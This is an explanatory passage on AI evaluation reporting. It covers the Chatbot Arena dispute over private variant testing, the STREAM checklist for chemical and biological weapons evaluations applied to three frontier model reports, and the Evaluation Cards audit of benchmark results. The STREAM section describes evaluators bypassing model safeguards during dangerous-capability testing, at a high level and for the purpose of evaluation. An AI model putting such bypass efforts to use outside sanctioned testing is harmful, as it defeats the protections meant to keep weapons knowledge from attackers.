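Much of the argument over the size of the effect came from mixing up these two quantities. The operator criticized a simulation that it said showed a gain of 100 points. In the revised paper, Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box still gives about 100 for ten. Both figures measure the best variant's lead over the average one. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operator argued that the result came entirely from the spread the researchers had assumed. It also said that helping developers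 find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

The two sides have similar estimates of the inflation caused by random error alone. Arena reported about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The paper's appendix gives 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, but its approximation is too high for so few variants. Using the exact factor of 2.25 with the paper's own standard error gives about 14 points.

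When variants differ, readers need to know more than how many were tested to correct a score. Subtracting 15 points in the example above would be too much, and the right correction depends on how widely the true ratings vary. Readers could estimate that spread if they saw the scores of all ten variants. This is a good reason for Singh and colleagues' proposal that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private variants.

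Even a real gain may matter only on this leaderboard. Arena's visitors might prefer a variant because it is friendlier or formats its answers more heavily, as with Meta's experimental entry. A company that wants a model for checking contracts may not benefit from that improvement, and it could not learn this from the rating, even after a statistical correction.

### Unequal access to the votes and questions

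Developers who test models on the leaderboard also receive visitors' questions, which they can use to improve later models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Developers get extra questions by testing private variants, and the operator also shows some models more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in about 34% of the battles the researchers sampled, compared with a high of about 3% for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit developer.

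Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models, because their share was 40.9% in its own statistics. The two figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues count open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones. They give 8.9% for fully open-source models, and the two groups together come to 38.6%.

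Past questions are useful partly because visitors repeat them. Of the questions Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model on data mixes containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the leaderboard, the versions beat a small Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. The paper's widely quoted 112% gain is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve.

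Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by a language model, with no human votes. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style questions, but it doesn't show how many rating points a developer would gain on the leaderboard itself.

### What survived the exchange, and the current rules

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. Cohere competes with the companies the paper criticises, and The Logic reported that Cohere's latest model ranked 19th at the time. Another author had a post at the Allen Institute, which also has models on the leaderboard. The rest were at Princeton, Stanford, the University of Waterloo and MIT. The paper discloses Cohere's entries and that problems with one of them prompted the study. Readers can check the selection calculation themselves, but they have to rely on the researchers for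 the counts of private variants.

Arena's list of factual objections did not dispute the count of 27 Meta variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* still gives that number in its abstract for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, but no longer names Meta there. The abstract also keeps the estimates of data access and the 112% gain on ArenaHard. The 100-point gain did not hold up as a measure of how much selection overstates a model's rating.

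The charge that private testing was an "unstated policy" was partly right. Arena pointed to rules that LMSYS (2024) had published a year earlier, which restricted the leaderboard to publicly available models. But Arena also promised that a future version would explicitly allow developers to test several variants, so the earlier rules had apparently been unclear on this. The two sides did not settle whether large companies received special treatment. Arena said that any developer could run private tests if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some developers knew about the option, because they found no academic laboratory using it.

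In another reply, the operator stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that this missed the point, because the developer can decide which model to release after seeing the scores.

Developers can still test several variants and report only the best. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets them test unreleased variants under anonymous labels, see the results privately and withdraw a variant at any time. They cannot stop a test of a model that is already public, and Arena will publish the model's score. If a model is listed at launch under the early-release option, its developer must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one to be released. Arena removes the entry if the two differ, which addresses the problem with Llama 4.

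Arena now also keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles. Singh and colleagues had found 205 public models that had almost stopped appearing, when the operator's official list of retired models contained 47. Arena has not adopted their proposals to ban withdrawing scores and to set a published limit on private variants. They suggested a limit of three at a time.

If a developer tested a model privately before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes reduce the inflation because the developer didn't use them to select the model. If the original votes still count, an equal number of new ones would cut an average excess of 15 points to between 7 and 8. The policy doesn't specify how many new votes are enough or whether the old ones remain in the score. It also doesn't require Arena or the developer to publish how many variants the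 developer tested or what the others scored.

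## STREAM: a reporting checklist applied to three model reports

An AI model report can leave out dozens of details about its chemical and biological weapons tests, from the format of the questions to the time human experts had to answer them. In August 2025, eight researchers published STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), a checklist of what such a report should contain. Two months later, three of them checked published reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against it. Even the best-documented tests met only about half of the criteria that applied to them.

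### The standard and its scoring

Two of STREAM's eight authors worked at METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities; two at SecureBio; two at GovAI, a research institute for AI policy; and one at Stanford University. The eighth, Tegan McCaslin, was independent. McCaslin and colleagues started from a checklist that Luca Righetti of GovAI had written in 2024. The three lead authors expanded it separately, merged their drafts, and asked 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for comments. Five people then tried a near-final version on two model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response.

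Version 1 covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers. It leaves out red-teaming, in which experts probe a model freely, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. It also gives credit only for what the model report contains. For example, a developer gets no credit for a human baseline if the human experts' scores appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

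The standard has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | Mistake it helps readers avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Treating a score on one narrow skill as a verdict on the whole danger |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Comparing percentages from tests that differ in questions, format or marking |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Mistaking a weak attempt at testing for a weak model |
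| Model performance | 3 | Taking an average for the most the model can do |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Calling a score high or low with nothing to compare it with |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Assuming that the developer's conclusion depended on the results |

Each criterion has a minimum and a longer list of details for full credit. A report gets half a point for meeting the whole minimum and a full point for adding all or most of the other details. For statistical uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or something similar. Full credit also requires the number of runs, and the values must be written out as numbers so that readers don't have to estimate them from a graph. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it gets full credit on every criterion.

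For many criteria, a developer can meet the minimum by admitting that it did not do something, such as run tests under other conditions or compare its automated grader with human experts. Requiring these statements helps because a developer could otherwise omit a bad result without readers knowing that it existed. A developer that follows the standard can hide an unfavourable extra test only by writing something false. It can still leave out details that the standard requires only "where applicable", such as problems that arose while the human experts were taking the test, without readers noticing. McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders will often be unable to tell whether there was anything to report.

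### Scores that rule a danger in or out

Under the threat relevance category, a developer must explain whether a test could provide strong evidence that the model has a dangerous capability (a "rule in" result) or lacks it (a "rule out" result). For full credit, the developer must also give the scores that would count as such evidence, justify them, and state whether it chose them before or after running the test. If the test plays no real part in the risk assessment, the developer can say so instead.

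Easy tests are better for ruling a capability out, and hard tests for ruling it in. Take the reader who starts with a 20% estimate that a model is dangerous. Suppose 95% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones would score above the threshold on an easy test. On a hard test, 40% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones would. For a score below the threshold on the easy test, Bayes' rule gives:

P(dangerous | below) = (0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.01 / 0.33 ≈ 3%

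The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Test | Chance of danger after a score below the threshold | Chance of danger after a score above it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3% | 28% |
| Hard | 13% | 91% |

A developer can truthfully write that its model "scored below our threshold" whether the test was easy or hard. A low score on an easy test should be almost enough to conclude that the model lacks the capability, but a reader who concludes the same from a hard test will be far too confident. STREAM also requires an example question, which gives readers some idea of the difficulty if the developer says whether the question is typical.

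### Elicitation and the best score

STREAM's elicitation criteria cover the model version, the active safeguards, and the evaluators' methods. Safeguards can hide what a model knows by causing it to refuse questions. A model that refuses half of the questions and answers 80% of the rest correctly scores 40% overall. SecureBio ran into this problem when comparing a pre-release model with older ones on two biology tests. Two of the older models refused 35% to 90% of the questions but outscored the new one after SecureBio corrected for refusals.

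Developers therefore have to report whether they tried to bypass the safeguards. To get full credit, they must also report how hard they tried. In one of the standard's invented examples, a team spends 240 person-hours developing ways to bypass the safeguards, then another 12 on a single test that the model keeps refusing. Readers can compare those hours with the effort they would expect from an attacker. Developers can instead test a version without safeguards, but the training that removes them can also damage the model's abilities. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both versions, and mention an OpenAI model that did better on two such tests with its safeguards than without.

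To meet the minimum standard for methods, a report must briefly describe the prompts, number of attempts, tools and harness. Full credit requires details such as sample prompts, limits on time or text, and the data used for any extra training. A phrase like "custom fine-tuning" is not enough, because it could describe a brief effort or a serious attempt to match what an attacker might do.

The performance criteria deal with a related error, relying on the average score alone. In the standard's sample results, one model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run. When a model gives weapons advice, one dangerous answer may matter more than many harmless ones.

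For full credit, the detailed rubric also requires developers to state whether the published score is the highest they obtained under any condition. A report that omits this can still earn half a point. The requirement addresses the reverse of the selection problem in Chatbot Arena, since developers benefit from publishing their highest score on a leaderboard, but the lowest score looks best on a test for dangerous knowledge. If a developer ran ten equally good setups and published the lowest result, that result would understate the model's ability by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

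### Baselines

A developer that compares its model with people must describe who those people were, how they scored, and the conditions in which they worked. Experts who are rushed or poorly paid may score below their ability and make the model look more dangerous than it is. In the standard's example, 15 experts with PhDs have eight hours and internet access but no AI tools, and they are paid $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores.

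These experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The model's 47.3% has an interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The intervals overlap slightly, which might suggest that the experts' lead could be chance. But if the two errors are independent, the gap of 14.7 points has its own 95% interval:

14.7 ± √(10.3² + 5.2²) ≈ 14.7 ± 11.5, or about 3 to 26 points

The experts therefore probably outperform the model under standard elicitation, but they no longer lead when stronger elicitation raises the model's score to 63.7%. A reader can work this out only if the report gives the uncertainty in both the human and model scores.

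Some tests have no human baseline because one would be too expensive, legally difficult or uninformative. The developer must then explain the omission and provide another comparison, such as an expert panel's view of which scores would be worrying. It can also compare the model with other models, but McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last even as the series reaches dangerous levels of capability.

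Two recent reports rely on comparisons of this kind. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that its model performs at or below the level of three similar open models on chemical and biological tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares its model with 12 open models. Releasing a model may add little danger if anyone can already download an equally capable one. That is a reasonable argument about the effect of one release, but it doesn't show whether the models in the comparison are safe.

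### What would have changed the conclusion

The last category covers how a developer gets from results to a risk level. It includes falsification conditions, which are results, alone or in combination, that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. The report must describe what would have produced a higher risk rating. For full credit, it must also state whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand, either publicly or with a credible outside organisation.

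If a developer would have called its model "low risk" whatever the tests found, dangerous and safe models would be equally likely to get that label. A reader who thought the model had a 20% chance of being dangerous should therefore keep that estimate. Falsification conditions help show that the conclusion could have been different. In the standard's example, the developer would raise the rating if the model met at least three of five conditions, including beating the expert average on two or more benchmarks and improving novices' results by 30 percentage points. If the report also gives the results, readers can check how many conditions the model met and how close it came to a higher rating. The developer may change its mind about the conditions later if it says so.

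Reported disagreements show how firmly the people closest to the evidence hold the conclusion. In another invented example, three of the eight members of a safety team object to a "medium risk" rating. One wants a higher rating as a precaution, one wants four to six more weeks of red-teaming, and one expects the model's abilities to improve faster than forecast. Three outside experts then vote two to one for the medium rating, and the company's leaders keep it but bring forward the next evaluation. A report that gave only the rating would falsely suggest a consensus. This criterion depends heavily on the developer's honesty, because the developer decides which disagreements are notable and outsiders cannot check.

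The category also includes a forecast of how much better the model might perform over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if anyone will be able to download it. The remaining item is how long the safety team had to study the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues cite news reports of past releases in which testers had only hours or days.

### Detail that would help an attacker

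Some of this information is dangerous to publish. A full account of elicitation might teach an attacker how to bypass safeguards, and a realistic test question might describe how to modify a pathogen. Redaction is sometimes enough. In a sample question and answer from the standard, bracketed labels replace the pathogen, the trait to be enhanced and the laboratory steps. One label gives the length of the missing steps, so readers still know that a good answer contains about 600 words of procedure. A note adds that the question is close to average difficulty for the test.

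If redaction would remove evidence that readers need, McCaslin and colleagues propose an attestation. The developer gives the withheld material to an independent organisation, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that organisation's statement about it in the model report. The developer then loses no marks for the omission.

Attestation also changes a developer's incentives and removes secrecy as a good excuse for saying nothing about elicitation. In the five-level disclosure example, a developer at level 4 stayed silent to protect a trade secret. If an outsider could confirm its level without revealing the secret, that developer would gain by disclosing it was at level 4, and readers could again infer that a silent developer was at level 5.

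Readers of an attestation have to trust an outsider's judgment of evidence they can't see, so it matters what the outsider saw and which question the outsider answered. A statement that elicitation "followed best practice" is much more useful than one that the outsider received a document. STREAM requires only that the attestation be relevant to the withheld information, and its reporting template has no field for an attestation. One of the model answers describes six government experts who "confirmed" the developer's testing process, but this is the developer's own account.

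*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of information that a developer could give an outside evaluator about its internal tests. At the lowest level, the developer makes bare assertions, such as a yes or no answer on whether any internal results conflict, and the evaluator could do little more than repeat them. The middle level adds methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the highest adds full internal reports and red-teaming transcripts. METR later used attestation with redacted evidence in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

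### How the three reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. They chose one public report from each of three companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks, and required each report to cover one of the most advanced models of the time and contain enough information to grade. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or had written too little about these risks, so the sample comes from the industry's more open companies.

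Two of the three authors independently judged each benchmark against every applicable criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one of them did the initial assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. All three then met to discuss every judgment and voted on the few they could not agree on. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered its objections before settling the grades.

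For each criterion, Reed and colleagues recorded the best treatment they found for any test in any of the reports. By this measure, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met, including 8 that were fully met, and no report met the other 7. On STREAM's points scale, that comes to 12 out of 23. No company published a report this good, because the total combines the best parts of all three. The results for single evaluations were lower:

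| Report | Evaluation | At least partly met | Applicable criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 | 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its highest count, on a set of biology research tasks | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its highest count, on two benchmarks | 5 | 19 |

The total of 23 is lower than the standard's 28 criteria, which Reed and colleagues also mention. This is probably because some criteria are alternatives. Three apply only to human graders and three only to automated ones, so three don't apply to a test with one kind of grader. If the test has a human baseline, the two criteria for tests without one don't apply either, which leaves 28 − 3 − 2 = 23. A multiple-choice test needs neither kind of grader, so 20 criteria apply, or 19 if it also has no human baseline. For a written test without a human baseline,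 22 apply.

By this reckoning, it is odd that only 20 criteria were counted as applicable to ProtocolQA. OpenAI had converted the benchmark from multiple choice to open-ended questions, so the grading criteria should apply. If 23 criteria applied and the count of 11 stayed the same, the share would fall from 55% to 48%. The paper's main text doesn't explain why the number is 20.

Each company left out details that another had included. All three reports used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Google's report gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, and the other two did the reverse. A developer could fix gaps like these by adding a few sentences or copying figures from the benchmark's original paper.

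Reed and colleagues highlight three items missing from all the reports: an example question, a full account of elicitation, and concrete falsification conditions. Without a full account of elicitation, readers can't tell how reassuring a low score is. For falsification, Anthropic had published a threshold for each benchmark, but not how many thresholds the model would have to cross to receive a higher rating. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, but suggest that it could still publish an illustrative set of results that would be worrying, without being bound by it.

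### A virology test in two versions

The Virology Capabilities Test presents a problem in a laboratory protocol and a list of possible answers. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer on the list. The two versions give different impressions of o3 and its predecessor, o1:

| Version | o1 | o3 |
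|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, as in OpenAI's report | 59% | 59% |
| All correct answers, as SecureBio later tested it | 35% | 44% |

SecureBio's results show that o3 improved on o1 by 9 points, or about a quarter, at solving virology problems. But a reader of OpenAI's report would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this, and so probably no more dangerous in this respect.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its saturation point, the score at which better models stop scoring higher. This could happen if many of the remaining questions were ambiguous or had faulty answer keys. Guessing also hides differences between models, because the model that knows less has to guess more often. With five options and one correct answer, a blind guess succeeds 20% of the time, which would shrink a 9-point difference in knowledge to about 7 points. If a model must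 instead find the right combination of one or more of the five options, there are 31 possibilities and a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time.

Chance could account for much of the rest. OpenAI's report gave no confidence intervals for this test. If the test had 300 questions, two scores of 59% would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true difference of up to about 8 points in either direction. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the answer format wasn't the only thing that changed.

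OpenAI did disclose that it used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. A report written today would have to acknowledge and justify the difference to get full credit under STREAM. That would warn readers not to treat equal scores as proof of equal ability, but they could learn the scores on the harder version, 35% and 44%, only from someone who ran it.

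### A missing baseline and a private test

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests. The new model was somewhat better on each, which suggests only steady progress. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts from published papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. If a model must score below experts to rule out a dangerous capability, none of the six tests clearly ruled one out. The expert scores were already public, but readers of Google's report would have had to look for them in several papers. This is a good argument for STREAM's rule that only information in the model report counts.

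The experts in the added baseline took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge in a caption. The experts would probably have scored higher on Gemini's version, so the comparison makes the model look better than it should.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", described as covering biological weapons and specific steps in turning an agent into a weapon. A reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or whether a vague summary would have earned a mark. The score could reflect anything from textbook knowledge to practical help with a weapon. One redacted question and answer would narrow this down, and would reveal far less of the test to future models than publishing the whole set. The score would still be imprecise, because with 33 questions a result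 near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 17 points on either side.

### How far to trust the grades

Three reports from one spring can't represent the industry, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. All three graders had helped write the standard, so they knew what each criterion meant but may have been less likely to notice if one was unclear or unimportant. They published their reasons for each grade in a spreadsheet, so others can challenge the grading. STREAM requires developers to report agreement between human graders, but the paper's main text gives no figure for how often the two analysts agreed before discussion.

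The totals also weight all criteria equally. Stating the number of questions earns as much credit as explaining what would have changed the conclusion. Two reports that each meet 11 criteria could therefore differ greatly in how much they help readers judge a risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a more favourable impression of the reporting on the same models. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rated the level of detail as "high" for Claude Opus 4 and "moderate" for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It credited Anthropic with reporting more than ten evaluations, including an uplift trial and expert red-teaming, both of which fall outside STREAM. A report can cover many tests but describe each incompletely. The institute also credited Google with some human baselines, which Reed and colleagues did not find for the benchmarks they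 examined.

A test can be uninformative even if its report satisfies every item on the STREAM checklist. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk have quickly saturated, with models approaching perfect scores and clearly beating experts. The Virology Capabilities Test was an exception. If dangerous and safe models all score near 100%, even a perfectly documented score should not change a reader's estimate of a model's risk.

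### Since the comparison

McCaslin and colleagues expected to revise the standard and thought it would be fairly easy to extend to risks such as cyberattacks. By October 2026, there was no sign of a second version, an official extension or a published STREAM grading of a 2026 model report.

The 2025 standard includes preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who had run them. Participants without the model may still come across AI-written answers on the internet or use a chatbot after hours, which makes the model's effect look smaller. Those with the model may not know how to use it well. If the participants are the company's own employees, they may be more skilled than the attackers they stand in for. The standard recommends reporting how the study recruited and trained people, what it did to prevent cheating, and how small an effect it could have detected. *Principles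 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a separate set of guidelines for such experiments, avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* provides a separate standard for reporting the risks of models that a company uses internally.

Outsiders have continued to grade companies on broader measures. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−. All three got a C+ for risk assessment. These grades combine many indicators for a whole company, so they don't show whether a particular test report is complete. The index's web summary, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, adds that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds,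 which would make it hard to state falsification conditions.

The closest recent equivalent for a single model is *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which uses only public evidence and doesn't apply STREAM. Anthropic had concluded that the model could not replace the specialised expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers thought this was probably right, but noted that it depended heavily on the judgment of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons.

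The reviewers also questioned the elicitation on an automated test of RNA sequence design. Anthropic had disclosed that human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use and one million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The reviewers estimated from wages and token prices that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They recommended giving the model a larger budget or showing how its score changed as the budget grew. They could raise this objection because Anthropic had published the limits for both the humans and the model, as STREAM recommends.

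The reviewers could not examine the unpublished evidence behind the experts' judgments. Anthropic had given outside organisations a near-final version of the model to review for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour, but had disclosed no such review for chemical and biological risks. The reviewers wanted an independent assessor to see all the non-public data behind the conclusion and publish its own assessment.

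## Evaluation Cards: combining published results into one record

Reed and colleagues had to search several papers for the expert scores that would have put Google's results in context. Evaluation Cards, a website and reporting format launched in June 2026, automates a similar search for the scores of AI models. It gathers results that developers, leaderboards and independent testers have published, puts results for the same model and test side by side, and shows which details are missing. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* describes the project as the work of a community of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation.

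### From a bare score to a path

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) based the format in *Evaluation Cards* on a review of earlier advice. They found 748 candidate papers and kept the 52 that proposed practices or reporting standards for AI evaluation. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations, ranging from the design of a test to its later maintenance. The format includes only items that are likely to appear in published documents, so it leaves out most of evaluators' internal decisions, such as pilot runs or fixes partway through a test.

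They also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists at nine organisations. The abstract and two passages in the appendices give the number as 10, but the table of participants lists 12. Technical staff wanted to see the test settings, while policy staff had little time and wanted clear conclusions. The website therefore offers a research view and a plain-language summary of the same data.

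The summary can overstate what is undocumented. For ordinary tests, the paper's formula checks only for the settings that control the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers. If either is missing, the summary includes the message "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented". A developer that published its prompt but not its length limit would get this message.

The scores and test settings come from Every Eval Ever, a shared database of results. Descriptions of the tests come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a tool that uses a language model to draft a summary from a benchmark's papers and web pages. Public catalogues supply facts about the models, such as release dates. Before combining these sources, the software has to identify "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as the same model.

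The software also has to split some records. For example, one record from HELM, a Stanford test suite, gives GPT-4o's scores on five benchmarks and their average, 63.4%. The software splits this record into six entries, so the score of 71.3% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, appears alongside other organisations' MMLU-Pro results. It keeps the average out of wider comparisons.

Each score gets a path with five levels. Reuel and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on "MATH":

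| Level | In the example | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Family | MATH | The group of related tests |
| Composite | Artificial Analysis | The collection in which the score appeared |
| Benchmark | MATH-500 | The particular set of questions |
| Split | Advanced math | The part of that set the score covers |
| Metric | Accuracy | The scoring rule |

The path shows readers that 0.994 doesn't cover every test called MATH, or even all of MATH-500. Elsewhere, the paper lists Artificial Analysis's score for GPT-5 on MATH-500 as 98.9%. The two figures are compatible if the higher one covers only the advanced questions, but Reuel and colleagues don't explain the difference. LLM Stats, another site that collects scores, gives 84.7% for the same model and benchmark.

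### What the four signals measure

Evaluation Cards applies four automatic checks, called signals. One of them, reproducibility, concerns whether an outsider could rerun the test. In the June version, the software flags a result unless its record includes the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary. For agents, the record must also include the harness, the plan and the limits on the run.

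Completeness is the share of 28 fields that contain information about a benchmark, such as its purpose, scoring rules and known limitations. A full field counts as 1, an empty one as 0, and a partly filled one as a fraction. A benchmark with 20 full fields, four half-filled ones and four empty ones would score:

(20 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0) / 28 = 22 / 28 ≈ 79%

The quality of the test does not affect the completeness score. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high score as proof of a rigorous evaluation.

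The provenance signal shows whether a score came from the developer, an independent organisation or a collaboration between them. It also shows whether anyone else has reported a score and lists risks associated with the benchmark.

The comparability signal flags scores for the same model, benchmark and metric if they differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. It covers differences between organisations and between one organisation's own setups. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, the difference is:

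(98.9 − 84.7) / (100 − 0) = 14.2%

This is well above the threshold, so a reader would know to look for differences in how the organisations ran the test.

A fixed threshold suits some tests better than others. On a test with 30 questions, two more correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points, so luck alone can trigger the flag. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the signal does not account for such random variation. The threshold can also miss a large disagreement near the top of the scale. Scores of 99% and 95% are only four points apart, but the lower score means five times as many errors.

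### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied these checks to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The abstract gives 101,843 results and the body of the paper gives 101,955. An introductory guide from the EvalEval Coalition, also from June, gives the higher figure but counts 632 benchmarks. The paper's count of 635 is hard to reconstruct, because an appendix describes starting with 555 entries and having more after removing duplicates.

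Each of the four main findings has a different denominator:

| Finding | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic reproducibility field is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Completeness of the median benchmark's documentation | 10.7% | 28 fields for each of 635 benchmarks |
| Only one party has reported a score | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
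| Organisations' scores differ by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores for the same model, benchmark and metric |

The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% of the combinations in the first row, and the temperature from 93.9%. For agents, the plan and limits were always missing. The audit also compared 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an independent evaluator had reported results. On average, the independent records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' records contained none.

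A blank field shows only that the information did not reach the database. A developer may have given the temperature in a document that nobody entered, so the blank fields don't show how often developers disclose their settings. The basic settings also don't apply to every test. In some multiple-choice tests, the evaluator reads the probability that the model assigns to each option, so there is no written answer whose length could matter. The June formula still flagged those results.

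The 10.7% figure for documentation corresponds to three of 28 fields and mostly reflects how many benchmarks Auto-BenchmarkCards has processed. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching description, so the median benchmark almost certainly lacks one. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the others 11%. A benchmark with an excellent paper could therefore score about 11% until the software describes it. No benchmark can currently score much above 93%, because two of the 28 fields are empty for all of them.

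When only one party has reported a score, that party is often a third party rather than the developer. For MMLU-Pro, 95.5% of models had only third-party results. Developer-only scores were most common on tests of agents, at 15.1%, and rare on safety tests, at 0.8%. Even so, readers can rarely check one organisation's score against another's.

The audit gives two very different rates of disagreement. Several parties had reported scores for 1.8% of pairs, or about 900, and their scores diverged in 7.2% of those. Scores also diverged in 51.9% of the 181 groups that could be compared on the same metric. Reuel and colleagues present the two rates as equivalent, but they have different denominators. The 181 groups can come from at most 181 pairs, so more than 700 of the 900 pairs apparently had no scores on the same metric to compare. The 7.2% figure counts those pairs as if their scores agreed.

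The 51.9% figure is therefore a better estimate of how often scores diverge when a comparison is possible. But it covers only 181 groups, and these may not be typical, because organisations may be more likely to retest a model when they doubt its published score. Some of the diverging scores may also come from different models. One example in the paper is Llama 3.2, which has an MMLU-Pro score of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the example doesn't specify which size each organisation tested.

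### What automatic extraction can miss

Reuel and colleagues sampled 200 names each of models, benchmarks and metrics and checked by hand whether the software had identified them correctly. It was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If these errors are independent, all three names would be right about two thirds of the time:

0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774 ≈ 66%

The share of results with correct names may be higher, because the sample gave rare names the same weight as common ones. Mistakes can distort the main findings in either direction. The software creates false disagreements when it treats two different benchmarks as one, and it hides that several organisations have reported on the same benchmark when it splits that benchmark into two.

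The database also lacks any result that nobody has added. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this, but the EvalEval Coalition is less cautious in its advice to policymakers. It describes the absence of safety evaluations from the collection as a finding in itself, and treats an undisclosed detail as a claim that someone intentionally did not make. But a missing result could mean that the developer never ran the test, ran it and withheld the result, or published a result that nobody added to the database. A gap can still be informative if every rival has a score on the same test, because the reader then knows what to ask the developer.

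The website has grown since the audit. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* counts 134,652 combinations, of which 78% lack at least one setup detail. The drop from 96.5% is not evidence of better reporting, because both the definition and the collection have changed. The Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* gives the current rules. The software checks up to eight items, and any of several fields can satisfy each one. It no longer expects a temperature or length limit when the evaluator scored the test from probabilities.

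The new rules also give developers a reason to say less. The number of attempts, for example, matters only for agents, so the software skips that item if nothing in the record indicates that the model ran as an agent. A developer that leaves out the number of attempts can therefore avoid a flag by also leaving out any mention of its agent setup.

### Other formats

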